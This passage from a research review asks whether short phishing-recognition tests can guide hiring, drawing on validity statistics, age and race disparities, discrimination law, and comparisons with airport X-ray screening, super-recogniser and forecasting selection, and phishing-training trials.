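In the busier session, participants spent half as long on each email, but they did not click on more phishing. Eight people clicked at least once in that session and 12 in the quieter one, a difference that could easily be chance. Fourteen of the 26 participants said they had ignored at least three of the four phishing emails as irrelevant, so many avoided the phishing without really judging it. One participant finished the quiet session early, went back to the less relevant emails and clicked on phishing links.

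Fifteen people clicked on a phishing email that seemed to be about the event, compared with five who clicked on an unrelated one. The gap was eight people in the busy session (eight against none) and six in the quiet one (eleven against five). Zhuo and colleagues suggest that relevance matters mainly when people are busy, because the difference was statistically significant only in the busy session, but the two gaps are too similar to support that conclusion.

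The same experiment provides limited evidence on whether workload changes who is most susceptible. Of the 26 participants, four clicked in both sessions, ten in neither and twelve in only one. The correlation between sessions was about 0.05, so people who clicked in one session were hardly more likely than others to click in the other. However, each session had only two phishing emails. Based on the university records that Hydari and colleagues analysed, results from two sessions this short would correlate at only about 0.2 even if workload made no difference, and 26 people are too few to distinguish 0.05 from 0.2.

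Relevance is more likely to change who does well, because in a real organisation it varies from person to person. A fake invoice fits an accountant's work better than a chemist's. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025), a large field study, reports that susceptibility differed markedly between economic sectors and between departments within a company. These differences may partly reflect the kinds of people each department employs. Some pretexts also worked much better than others, especially limited offers.

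In that study, an email's detection difficulty on the NIST Phish Scale did not significantly predict dangerous responses. However, the scale closely matched click rates in the study by Canham and colleagues, and *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) used it in a trial with 12,511 people. An employer therefore can't rely on making a test harder to make it more like work.

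Everyone who takes the Kelly Harmon test reads the same person's mail, so the test can't show that an accountant is especially vulnerable to fake invoices. Familiarity can also protect people. Zhuo and colleagues' review suggests that bank employees are more likely to notice something odd in an email that claims to come from a bank. An employer could base the test on the job it is filling, but that would favour candidates who had already done similar work, and their advantage might disappear once the others learned the job.

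### Attackers who adapt

Attackers keep changing their emails, while those in a test stay the same. Language models have made it cheap to write a different message for each target. BIFOLD, an AI research institute in Berlin, describes a field experiment with 7,741 people that compared manually written and AI-generated phishing, each in a generic and a personalised version. Personalised AI emails drew 2.4 times as many clicks as generic phishing. Emails written by people still worked best, but the automated personalisation cost about $0.03 per email. According to Phishing Tackle, a security company, the researchers' system could produce a tailored message from just an email address.

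If personalisation multiplied everyone's risk by 2.4, the ranking would stay the same but would be less useful. Over 60 emails, the chance of clicking at least once would rise from 26% to 52% for someone with a 0.5% chance of clicking on each generic email, and from 70% to 95% for someone with a 2% chance. The first person would still be the safer choice, but an attacker who spent $1.80 on 60 emails would have a better than even chance of getting a click from either of them.

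People might rank differently in real conditions than they do on the test. Those who look for clumsy wording and those who check web addresses can both score well on a test made of older phishing emails, but only the first group loses its main clue when a language model writes the email. Personalisation also works better on people about whom an attacker can find more information, and how much an attacker can find has little to do with how well those people judge emails.

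An average click rate for thousands of people doesn't show which of these effects is larger. To find out, researchers could test the same people on both older phishing emails and personalised AI emails, and see how closely the two scores correlate. With a reliability of 0.6 for each score, the correlation would be 0.60 if both kinds of email tested exactly the same skill, and 0.48 if they tested two skills with a true correlation of 0.8. A study would need about 275 people for an 80% chance of distinguishing these two cases.

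Sawyer and Hancock point out that as filters remove more attacks, people become more likely to miss those that remain. They add that an attacker could exploit this by deliberately keeping attacks rare, to defeat the person instead of the filter. Candidates who do well on a test where half the emails are phishing may not be the ones who stay alert through weeks of legitimate email.

### Tests that look more like a mailbox

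Researchers have tried to narrow these gaps with simulated mailboxes. Reithmaier and colleagues built PhishyMailbox, a free program that imitates a webmail service. Researchers can fill it with real phishing and legitimate emails in any proportion and set a time limit. The program records when a participant opens an email, looks at its header, hovers over a link, clicks on it or moves the email to a folder. For safety, it doesn't let participants see the website behind a link or open attachments.

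A record like this could distinguish Carla from Dev, because it shows who checks without prompting as well as who reaches the right verdict. It might also reveal risky ways of checking. Four participants in the workload experiment said they would click on any link or attachment and use what they found to decide whether the email was genuine.

Reithmaier and colleagues present their simulated mailbox as a way to make "ecologically valid" measurements, but they evaluated it only by having five researchers try the software and rate how easy it was to use. That evaluation doesn't show whether a simulated mailbox predicts behaviour better than an ordinary test.

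A realistic test also takes a long time. Zhuo and colleagues fitted four phishing emails into half an hour. If clicks in a simulated mailbox are as inconsistent as those in Hydari's university records, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about thirty phishing emails, or nearly four hours at that pace. Including a higher share of phishing emails would shorten the test, but participants would soon realise what it was about.

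An employer could instead use a short balanced test to measure recognition and a simulated mailbox to measure checking. People can check honest emails as well as phishing emails, so half an hour with 45 emails would provide 45 observations instead of four. The extra observations might not predict anything. Zhuo and colleagues found no sign that people who looked longer at the sender's details clicked less, although their sample was small. Applicants who know an employer is assessing them may also check far more carefully than they would on an ordinary working day.

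## How much would selecting people by such a test gain, and whom would it exclude?

Suppose an employer decides to hire by a short email test, despite the differences between the test and real work. How much the employer gains depends on how closely test scores track resistance to phishing, what share of applicants it takes, and how much the applicants differ. The best available correlation is the 0.21 that Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found in Florida. (They reported it as negative because they scored susceptibility, the opposite of resistance.)

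### From a correlation to a group of new staff

No study appears to have measured what hiring by an email test achieves, so the figures in this section are calculations unless they come from a named source. They assume that test scores and resistance follow normal curves, that average resistance rises in a straight line with the score, and that the job outcome resembles the one in Florida, which was how far people went with simulated phishing emails. Under those assumptions,

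gain in average resistance = correlation × average test score of those chosen

where both the gain and the score are in standard deviations above the average applicant. The top fifth of applicants score 1.40 standard deviations above average, so taking them raises average resistance by 0.21 × 1.40, or about 0.29 standard deviations.

The table repeats the calculation for other correlations. It also shows what share of those chosen would do well if half of all applicants would do well, and how often the higher scorer of two random applicants is also more resistant to deception.

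| Correlation | Gain from taking the top fifth | Share of those chosen who would do well | Higher scorer is more resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 0.14 SD | 56% | 53% |
| 0.21 | 0.29 SD | 62% | 57% |
| 0.30 | 0.42 SD | 67% | 60% |
| 0.40 | 0.56 SD | 72% | 63% |

The 0.10 row is close to the rough estimate of 0.13 for people of the same age. The 0.30 row matches the estimate corrected for error in the field score, and the 0.40 row is slightly above the estimate corrected for error in both the field score and the test.

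If an employer had 100 applicants for 20 posts, choosing at random would select about 10 people who would do well, and choosing by the test would select about 12. About 38 of the 80 people the employer rejected using the test would also have done well.

### Is a small gain worth having?

The main reason to use a weak test is that it costs little. Suppose a large employer hires 200 of 1,000 applicants a year. To use invented prices, suppose also that testing each applicant costs $5 and that each standard deviation of resistance to deception saves $500 per employee per year. The test would cost $5,000 and save about $29,000 in the first year, or $14,000 if the correlation were only 0.10. If a standard deviation of resistance were worth $50 instead, the test would save less than it cost that year.

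Selection also reduces rare failures by more than the average gain suggests. If one applicant in ten would fall for a phishing email in a given year, about 5.4% of the top-scoring fifth would. The people most likely to fall for phishing are far from the average, so a small shift in the whole distribution removes a large share of them. This result depends heavily on assuming normal distributions, an assumption that matters most at the extremes.

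For some employers, though, one successful attack does most of the damage. With 20 staff chosen at random, the chance that at least one falls for phishing during the year would be 88%, and choosing them by the test would lower it to 67%. With 100 staff, the chance is above 99% either way. (These figures assume that people fail independently of each other.) The attacker can also write to people the employer never tested.

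Rejecting only the worst scorers achieves less, although it sounds more cautious. If the employer rejected the lowest-scoring 20 of 100 applicants, about eight of those 20 would have done well. Of the 80 who passed, 53% would do well, compared with 50% of all applicants.

The gain is also smaller when applicants have similar scores. If their scores vary half as much as those of the Florida participants, who differed widely in age, the gain from selecting the top fifth is about 0.15 standard deviations instead of 0.29, and the correlation within the applicant pool is about 0.11.

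Applicants may also be able to cheat by practising on the test, since Pehlivanoglu and colleagues give a public GitHub address for it. If ten of the 100 applicants were average judges of email who had seen the answers, and all ten got top marks, they would take half of the 20 posts and the gain would fall from 0.29 to 0.18 standard deviations. An employer would need to keep writing new emails, which would add to the cost of the test.

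A test this weak could be worth using to break ties among many similar applicants for jobs in which falling for phishing does real harm, but a low score is a poor reason to reject someone who looks good on other evidence.

### How other hiring methods compare

Personnel psychologists have correlated many hiring methods with overall job performance, usually as rated by a manager. For years the standard summary was Schmidt and Hunter's (1998). In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the correlations were considerably lower than previously thought.

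The error was in a correction for range restriction, which occurs when the people in a study differ less from one another than the applicants an employer chooses from. The narrower range lowers the correlation, so researchers use a formula to raise it again. As Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, researchers usually took the size of the correction from studies that tested applicants and applied it to every study. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing staff, whose range is usually not much restricted, so the correction was much too large for them.

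The table gives the old and revised averages. The last column is the value a method would exceed in about nine settings out of ten.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

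In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same planned questions, and in a work sample, the candidate does part of the job. The figure for ability tests may still be too high for modern jobs. Sackett and colleagues cite a newer analysis of 113 studies from this century, which found an average of 0.16 before correction and 0.23 after.

The email test's 0.21 isn't directly comparable with these figures, because Sackett and colleagues corrected theirs for error in the performance ratings. A similar correction raises it to about 0.30, which looks as good as an ability test. However, the email test was only used to predict how people respond to phishing emails, which is easier than predicting performance in a whole job, as the other methods did. It would probably predict job performance much less well. The 0.21 also comes from a single study, whereas the revised estimates average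 many.

Few employers would use the email test alone, so its value depends on what it adds to their other selection methods. Suppose a structured interview correlates at 0.42 with the outcome an employer cares about, the email test correlates at 0.21 with the same outcome, and the two are uncorrelated. The best combination would correlate with the outcome at √(0.42² + 0.21²), or 0.47. Selecting the top fifth of candidates on this combination would raise the average outcome by 0.66 standard deviations, compared with 0.59 for the interview alone. The test would add 0.07, about a quarter of the gain from using it alone. It would add less if its scores overlapped with the interview's.

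The methods at the top of Sackett and colleagues' list tend to be those that employers design for a particular job. Sackett and colleagues take this as support for sampling the work people will do instead of measuring a general trait. An email test is a reasonable sample of the work of someone who sorts suspicious emails all day. For most other jobs, it measures a general but narrow trait.

Sackett and colleagues also distinguish maximum performance, which people reach when someone watches them for a short time, from typical performance over months. They expect ability to be less strongly related to typical performance, because effort matters more there. An email test measures maximum performance, whereas resisting phishing at work is typical performance.

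### Older applicants would fail more often

In the Florida study, d′ was lower by 0.008 for each additional year of age. The published results imply that d′ had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 among people of the same age, so two people 30 years apart would differ by 0.24 on average, or about 0.4 standard deviations.

If an employer took the top fifth of a pool with equal numbers of applicants aged 30 and 60, it would take 25.5% of the younger applicants and 14.5% of the older ones, so an older applicant's chance would be 57% of a younger applicant's. If it instead rejected only the lowest fifth, 85.5% of the younger applicants and 74.5% of the older ones would pass, a ratio of 87%. American employers often judge such ratios by the "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 80% is evidence that a test disadvantages a group. Only the lenient cut-off passes that rule, and it would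 still reject older applicants nearly twice as often as younger ones.

Not every email test would have this effect. In *Spot the Scam*, younger and older adults were equally good at telling scams from legitimate emails, before and after the training. But according to Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, older people have consistently been more vulnerable in field experiments with simulated phishing. An employer therefore has to compare scores by age to find out whether its own test favours the young.

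If the rough estimate of 0.13 is right, selecting the top fifth of applicants of the same age would gain only about 0.18 standard deviations of resistance, instead of 0.29. Age is a poor predictor of an individual's score, though. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found that scores varied more among older participants, so some older applicants would be among the best judges.

The email test may also produce a racial gap in scores. Sackett and colleagues report that White test-takers in the United States score on average 0.79 standard deviations higher than Black test-takers on general ability tests, compared with 0.23 in structured interviews. If email scores correlate at 0.44 with verbal reasoning, as Kleitman's data suggest, and differences in reasoning scores are the only source of the gap, the email test would show a gap of about 0.35 standard deviations. This is a guess from two unrelated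 datasets, but a gap of that size is large enough for an employer to check.

### What the law requires

Lawyers call a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group "disparate impact" in the United States and "indirect discrimination" in Europe. In both places an employer can defend such a rule by justifying it, so the strength of the evidence for a test matters legally as well as practically.

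American law treats age separately from race and sex. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, and an employer can defend a test by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Courts disagree about whether job applicants, and not just employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the Act. Two federal appeals courts have held that they can't, according to HR Dive's coverage of a case against Workday, whose software helps employers screen applicants. The California judge in that case disagreed and refused in March 2026 to dismiss the age claims, according to MLex's *Workday partly loses bid to dismiss US discrimination claims* (2026). Morse (2026), in *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit*, reports that in July she also refused to let Workday appeal immediately. The case is about software, but a ruling on whether applicants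 can bring these claims would apply equally to an email test.

The main federal law covering race and sex is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. If a test causes a disparate impact, the employer must show that the test is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. The 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures set out how employers can show this and are the source of the four-fifths rule.

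The federal government is now withdrawing that guidance. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest possible priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The office would presume that aptitude tests are job-related. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, have criticised that presumption. On 16 October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a rule for review that would rescind the interpretive parts of its Guidelines. The EEOC plans for the rule to take effect in January 2027.

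These changes make federal enforcement less likely, but they don't make an unvalidated test legally safe. The duty to show job-relatedness is in Title VII itself, and rejected applicants can still sue (National Law Review, *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, 2026). States can also act under their own laws. New Jersey has written disparate-impact liability into its rules, and Illinois will do so more broadly for employment from June 2027.

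In the United Kingdom, the Equality Act 2010 covers age, race, sex and other characteristics, and it protects the young as well as the old. A test that puts an age group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can show that it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The European Union's Employment Equality Directive of 2000, which each member state applies through its own legislation, sets a similar standard and requires the means to be appropriate and necessary.

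Protecting an organisation from fraud is surely a legitimate aim. The employer would find it harder to show that the test is a proportionate means, since it correlates at 0.21 with behaviour among volunteers, most of whom had no job. A rejected applicant could ask why the employer did not use a structured interview, a better email filter or a lenient cut-off instead.

### What an employer would have to do to validate the test

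Evidence from Florida can justify little more than a trial of the test. An employer that wants to validate the test for its own jobs first has to choose an outcome for it to predict, such as clicks on simulated phishing or recorded job performance.

If the real correlation is 0.21, a study needs about 176 people to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero. It would need about 780 people if the correlation were 0.10, and about 47 if it were 0.40. Even if a study of 176 people found a correlation of exactly 0.21, the 95% interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.35, so the test could be anything from nearly useless to worth having. Estimating the correlation to within 0.10 either way would take about 350 people.

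The study needs more people when the outcome is rare. If the employer records only whether each person ever fell for phishing, and one in ten did, it would need about 520 people, much as with the malicious files on home computers. If only one in a hundred did, it would need about 2,500. An employer that waits for real attacks to succeed would probably never have enough cases, which is a strong argument for using simulated attacks.

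The employer should also not use the scores for hiring while it is collecting the data. If it hires only the top fifth and follows them up, their scores will be so alike that a correlation of 0.21 shrinks to about 0.10. The employer would need nearly 800 new employees to detect a correlation that small, and might wrongly conclude that the test doesn't work. Instead, it could give the test to all applicants, hire by its usual methods and look at the scores later. Testing existing staff is faster, but Sackett and colleagues warn that staff and applicants may differ in how hard they try.

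Once it has the data, the employer can compare pass rates by age, sex and race at each possible cut-off, and check whether the test predicts behaviour among people of the same age. It should then try the chosen cut-off on new people, because a cut-off that looks best in one sample partly reflects luck. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology publishes professional standards for this work, which stay in place whatever happens to the federal Guidelines.

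An employer that hires 20 people a year would need almost nine years to reach 176 people. Smaller employers would have to pool their results, using the same test and the same simulated emails for similar jobs.

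## Where have short judgement tests been used to pick staff, and did they work?

Few employers can run their own validation study, but researchers have compared short tests with performance in some jobs that depend on judgement. Airport screeners are the closest match to people who check email for attacks, because they search many harmless bags for a rare, hidden threat. Other examples include police forces, which want people who are unusually good at recognising faces, and a large research project that set out to find people who could predict world events.

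### A test for people who search bags

Many European airports test applicants' visual abilities before hiring them, according to *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* (Hättenschwiler, Merks and colleagues, 2019). One of the tests is the X-Ray Object Recognition Test (X-Ray ORT), which psychologists at the University of Zurich developed. Applicants see 256 greyscale X-ray images of bags for four seconds each, and say whether each bag contains a gun or a knife. Half of the bags do. The test uses only these weapons because people who have never worked with X-rays already know their shapes. It makes them hard to spot by showing them at odd angles, behind other objects or in crowded bags. Viewing the images takes up to 17 minutes, and applicants also need time to answer and rate their confidence.

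The test is very reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha between 0.89 and 0.97. These figures probably come from scoring bags with and without weapons separately, so they should be compared with the 0.77 that Canfield and colleagues found for each kind of email, not the 0.59 for both kinds together. Most of the test's advantage comes from its length. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, Canfield's would reach about 0.96 with 128 emails of each kind, but it would then take over an hour at the pace of Pehlivanoglu's participants.

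Airports can compare screeners' test scores with their performance at work by using threat image projection. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the picture of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then shows the screener the answer. In a 2006 conference paper, Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger report a correlation of 0.41 between X-Ray ORT scores and how well 86 screeners detected these images over 17 months. The 95% interval is about 0.22 to 0.57. If applicants' scores predicted their later work equally well, hiring the top fifth would raise average detection by about 0.57 standard deviations, twice the 0.29 estimated for the email test.

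Better measurement explains much of the difference between the two tests. If the X-Ray ORT and the 17 months of records each have a reliability of 0.9, the true correlation is about 0.46. The equivalent estimate for the email test in Florida was 0.38. The two skills may be almost equally good predictors, but an employer can measure the X-ray skill much more precisely in half an hour.

The 86 screeners were existing staff, so the correlation doesn't show that applicants' scores predict how well they will do after training. Hardmeier and colleagues tried to address this by comparing 101 screeners hired with the help of the X-Ray ORT with 453 hired without it. Both groups took a different computer test, the Prohibited Items Test, which covers explosives, chemicals and other banned items as well as guns and knives. The group hired with the X-Ray ORT did much better, by about 1.6 standard deviations.

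The gap of 1.6 standard deviations is too large to be the effect of selection alone. Scores on the two tests correlate at 0.61, so selection could produce a gap that size only if the airport had hired roughly the top 1% of applicants. The groups also differed in age and experience. Those hired with the test averaged 35 years old and about a year in the job, while those hired without it averaged 49 years old and almost ten years in the job. Adjusting for these differences cut the share of variance explained by the hiring method from about 28% to 7%. Even the adjusted figure is doubtful, because everyone hired without the test had at least two years' experience, so the adjustment relied on an estimate of how they would have done after one. It also left out sex, although men made up 70% of those hired with the test and 31% of those hired without it.

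The comparison would be more convincing if the outcome had been screeners' detection of projected threats instead of their scores on another test. Hardmeier and colleagues had started such a study but had no results yet. The test is now a commercial product of the Center for Adaptive Security Research and Applications (CASRA), and Schwaninger and Hardmeier introduced the center's 2012 newsletter. In a datasheet, CASRA (2019) advertises 20% better detection by screeners chosen with the test, but this seller's claim does not replace an independent trial.

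A shorter test has had some success in the United States. In *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018) adapted a mobile game into a tablet test with 72 simulated bags. Government screening officers who did better on the test were also faster and more accurate at the checkpoint. The abstract describes the relation as significant but doesn't give its strength. The participants were again existing officers, and two of the three researchers co-owned a company that assesses screeners, according to a 2017 poster on the same work.

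### Are projected threats a fair measure of the job?

Projected images measure a screener's performance reliably only if they are difficult enough. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, correlated screeners' detection rates on even days with their rates on odd days. For 333 people who searched cabin bags, the correlation was only 0.33 after seven months. Nearly everyone found nearly all the images, so the scores did little to separate good screeners from weaker ones. For 74 people who searched hold baggage, where the images were harder, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen.

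The correlation of 0.41 with the X-Ray ORT was probably higher because the images were harder. The same test might have looked almost useless with the easy cabin images. Hardmeier and colleagues' score included false alarms, which only the systems for hold baggage recorded properly at the time.

Screeners can sometimes tell that a projected bomb is only a picture. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues therefore compared four years of projection records from a European airport with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of the tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding it. Starting from 79%, this means a detection rate of about 85% for a screener one standard deviation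 above average and 72% for a screener one standard deviation below.

That is a modest difference for a score based on about a thousand images per screener, though the result of a single covert test depends a good deal on luck. Buser and colleagues cite earlier work by Mitroff's group that found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one data set and none in another. X-Ray ORT scores are therefore reasonably linked to detection of projected threats, which is more weakly linked to detection of real ones. Comparing the X-Ray ORT directly with covert tests would show how well it predicts detection of real threats.

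### How closely does the test have to resemble the work?

Hättenschwiler and colleagues gave 128 students and 112 professional screeners a letter search like Peltier and Becker's. Both groups also searched simulated X-ray images for guns and knives. Scores on the two tasks correlated at 0.34 among students and 0.35 among professionals, or about 0.45 after correction for measurement error in both tasks. Scores on the X-Ray ORT and the Prohibited Items Test, which both use images of bags, correlated at 0.61 without correction.

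The letter search also did not measure what the professionals had gained from selection, training and experience, because a test that leaves out the content of a job can't measure skills that depend on it. The professionals were no better than students at finding letters, but they beat them on the bags by more than two standard deviations.

Hardmeier and colleagues' data may show the same thing. The Prohibited Items Test, which is closer to a screener's work, correlated at 0.54 with the detection of projected threats, compared with 0.41 for the X-Ray ORT. If both figures come from the same 86 people, the difference could be due to chance. Employers also couldn't give the more realistic test to applicants, because applicants wouldn't yet know what a bomb looks like in an X-ray.

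### Finding people who never forget a face

London's Metropolitan Police and other British agencies have units of super-recognisers, people with exceptional ability to recognise faces, according to Neuroscience News' *Facial recognition*. The best-known test for finding them is the long form of the Cambridge Face Memory Test. People learn six faces and then pick them out from groups of three, over 102 trials in which the pictures become harder to recognise. Researchers often require a score about two standard deviations above average.

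Ramon, Bobak and White (2019), in *Super-recognizers*, examined the claim that people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces can make police work more accurate, for example by identifying suspects in security footage. Using simulated data, they found that even ideally calibrated laboratory tests would bring only modest gains in accuracy.

If test scores correlate at 0.4 with accuracy on a police task, people who score more than two standard deviations above average on the test will average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean on the task. Only about one in eight of them will also be more than two standard deviations above average on the task, compared with about one in 44 people chosen at random. The test is therefore useful for drawing up a shortlist, but it can't justify treating everyone on the shortlist as an expert witness.

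In their reply, *Redefining super recognition in the real world*, Bate, Portch and colleagues agree that caution is warranted. They argue that most real tasks probably involve recognising a person rather than a face. An officer watching security footage may also see someone's build, walk and clothes, while the usual laboratory test shows only a face. They add that their own research casts doubt on how consistent superior face recognition is. The tests have also mostly used white faces, so a high score may be a weaker guide to how well an officer will recognise people who are not white.

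Recruitment has gone further than this evidence supports. UNSW's *Face facts* (2019) reports that security agencies and courts increasingly rely on super-recognisers, and that David White, one of Ramon's co-authors, thinks agencies should be wary of deferring to them. An agency could learn more by recording each officer's identifications and checking them against independent evidence, such as fingerprints. A conviction is weaker confirmation, because it may rest on the identification itself.

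### Choosing forecasters by their results

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers from 2011 to 2015, chose its best people by the accuracy of their forecasts, not by a special test. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and wars. Once the outcomes were known, the researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, and each year they named the top 2% of volunteers "superforecasters".

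Tetlock and Gardner (2015), in *Superforecasting*, report that forecasters' accuracy in one year correlated at about 0.65 with their accuracy in the next, and that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2%. With a correlation of 0.65 and normally distributed scores, only about 27% would be expected to stay there. The project put superforecasters into teams with one another, and good colleagues and encouragement probably helped more of them stay in the top 2%.

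Ability tests predicted forecasters' accuracy much less well than a year's results did. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found correlations of around 0.2 between accuracy and scores on tests of reasoning. With a correlation of 0.2, the top 2% on a test would be about 0.5 standard deviations more accurate than average, while the top 2% on a year's results would be about 1.6 more accurate. The volunteers were mostly well educated, so the tests might predict better among people who differ more in ability, but the correlation would have to be much higher to match a year's results.

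A forecasting track record takes a year or more to build. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a Forecasting Proficiency Test, which is meant to identify good forecasters sooner. To replace a track record, the test would have to predict accuracy on unresolved questions nearly as well as past accuracy does.

### How email tests compare

The table sets the email test beside the methods used in these three occupations.

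| | Baggage screening | Face recognition | Forecasting | Email test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the items resemble the work? | Closely | Partly | They are the work | Partly |
| Do people differ stably? | Yes | Probably | Yes | Somewhat |
| Does the truth become known? | Yes, for projected threats | Often not | Yes | Not during the test's use at work, unless the employer simulates attacks |
| Does an opponent adapt? | Yes | Sometimes | Seldom | Yes, cheaply and often |

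A baggage screener's whole task is to look at each bag for threats, so the X-ray test and the job both depend on recognizing them. An email test also shows people the kind of thing they will see at work, but an office worker has to remember to check emails as well as recognize the deceptive ones. This is why Carla did better than Dev in the test but worse at work. The problem mostly doesn't apply to an analyst who sorts reported emails all day, so the results from baggage screening are a better guide for that job.

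Attackers' adaptation is harder to deal with. People who smuggle weapons can hide them better, but a gun keeps roughly the same shape, and the X-Ray ORT measures how well people recognise it when it is hidden. Phishing messages have no fixed form, so the clues that help someone score well on a test may be missing from later attacks. Even projected threats become familiar over time. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, average detection rose over four years, perhaps partly because screeners had come to know the images. The airport was replacing at least 10% of them a year.

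Where researchers have both a test and a record of past results, the record predicts later performance better. Among the hold-baggage screeners, detection rates over eight months correlated at 0.75 with rates over the next eight, while X-Ray ORT scores correlated at 0.41 with detection of projected threats. Part of the 0.75 reflects response bias, because detection rates ignore false alarms. The gap is larger in forecasting, where the correlation is 0.65 for past results and 0.2 for the test, and forecasters don't get better Brier scores simply by predicting disaster every time.

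Simulated phishing can give an employer the same kind of record for email that projected images give for baggage screening. Going by Hydari's university records, each person's clicks on ten simulated emails should correlate at about 0.58 with their clicks on another ten, as long as the emails are similar and people don't change. That is well above the 0.21 for the ten-minute test. The record would still measure caution and interest as well as skill, and it exists only for people who already work there. The employer could give outside applicants a sample of the work, such as an hour of sorting reported emails, and then score their decisions on simulated attacks during a trial period.

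## Do the tests serve training better than selection?

Employers can also give an email test to existing staff. The scores might show who needs help, the test can give people practice with feedback, and comparing scores before and after a course might show whether it worked. All of this is worth doing only if people can learn to resist phishing. Laboratory studies mostly suggest that they can, but large workplace trials have found small benefits or none.

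### Two large workplace trials

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system that sent each of them one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. It randomly assigned them to five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked on the link in an email received embedded training, which means they landed on a page that explained the mistake. The page had either text to read or an exercise with questions, and gave either general advice or advice about that email. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error message that didn't mention phishing.

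Rozema and Davis ran their trial at an American financial technology firm, where training was compulsory and came before the simulated phishing. The firm randomly assigned staff to lecture videos with a quiz, to the same videos followed by exercises in spotting suspicious features, or to no training until the trial was over. Each person then received one simulated phishing email within three months.

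| | San Diego | Financial technology firm |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained staff | about 3,950 | 462 |
| Staff in training groups | about 15,800 | 12,049 |
| Simulated emails per person | 8 | 1 |
| Untrained staff who clicked | 13.8% | 9.8% |
| Staff in training groups who clicked | 12.0% | 10.5% |

The San Diego percentages are simple averages over the study's ten emails. Training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% interval 5% to 14%), and the average difference in click rates was 1.7 percentage points before rounding. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy.

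The effect was small partly because people saw the training only after clicking on an email, and most people in the training groups had not yet done so when a given email arrived. By a rough calculation from the published totals, about 30% had already seen some training. If the training helped only them, it lowered their click rate by about four to six percentage points, which would be a useful reduction.

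They probably did not learn this from the training pages, though. More than half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and people completed the training only 24% of the time. They may have benefited mainly from finding out that they had clicked on a phishing email, which people in the control group never found out. This explanation fits a later trial by Lain's group, described by Ho and colleagues, in which training worked no better than emails warning of consequences for failing again.

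People who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on later emails than people who saw one without completing it. The exercise may have taught them something, or careful people may be more likely to finish one. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because people who completed the pages of text did no better than those who didn't. But finishing an exercise meant answering every question, whereas finishing a page of text took one click, so completing an exercise may be a better sign of how careful someone is.

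The San Diego staff also took a compulsory security course every year. How recently they had taken it made no significant difference to how often they clicked. This is good evidence against a benefit that fades over the year, but it doesn't rule out a longer-lasting one, which would help people equally whether they took the course last month or ten months ago.

At the financial technology firm, the click rate was 10.6% among those who had only the videos and 10.4% among those who also did the exercises. Training had no statistically significant effect on clicking (p = 0.45) or on reporting the email (p = 0.42). Click rates rose from 7.0% for easy emails to 8.7% for medium and 15.0% for hard ones, but difficulty explained only 0.7% of the variance in clicking, and training explained almost none.

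Rozema and Davis conclude that the training was ineffective, but their control group of 462 untrained people is too small to show this. The 95% interval for the effect runs from about two percentage points fewer clicks to about three and a half more, which includes a benefit as large as San Diego's. The trial is better evidence that the exercises added little to the videos, since about 6,000 people took each version.

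Training may also have worked differently on hard emails, where its effect was nine to ten percentage points more favourable than on easy ones. Rozema and Davis call the overall interaction between training and difficulty non-significant, although its p-value was 0.014. However, only about 170 untrained people can have received a hard email, and the researchers had expected interactive training to help more with easy ones. Another trial should test this, because employers most need training to work on hard emails.

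### Do people learn from clicking?

Hydari and colleagues analysed university records and found that people who clicked on one simulated email were more likely to click on the next. They tried to determine whether clicking and then seeing the training page made people more likely to click again, or whether those people were more susceptible all along.

Every employee who clicked saw a training page, so the researchers had no untrained clickers and instead compared people who clicked with people who didn't. They gave extra weight to people whose response was surprising given their past clicks and reports, so that the two groups had similar histories. They also estimated each person's lasting susceptibility, partly from whether the person had clicked on the first email they received, and compared people with similar estimates.

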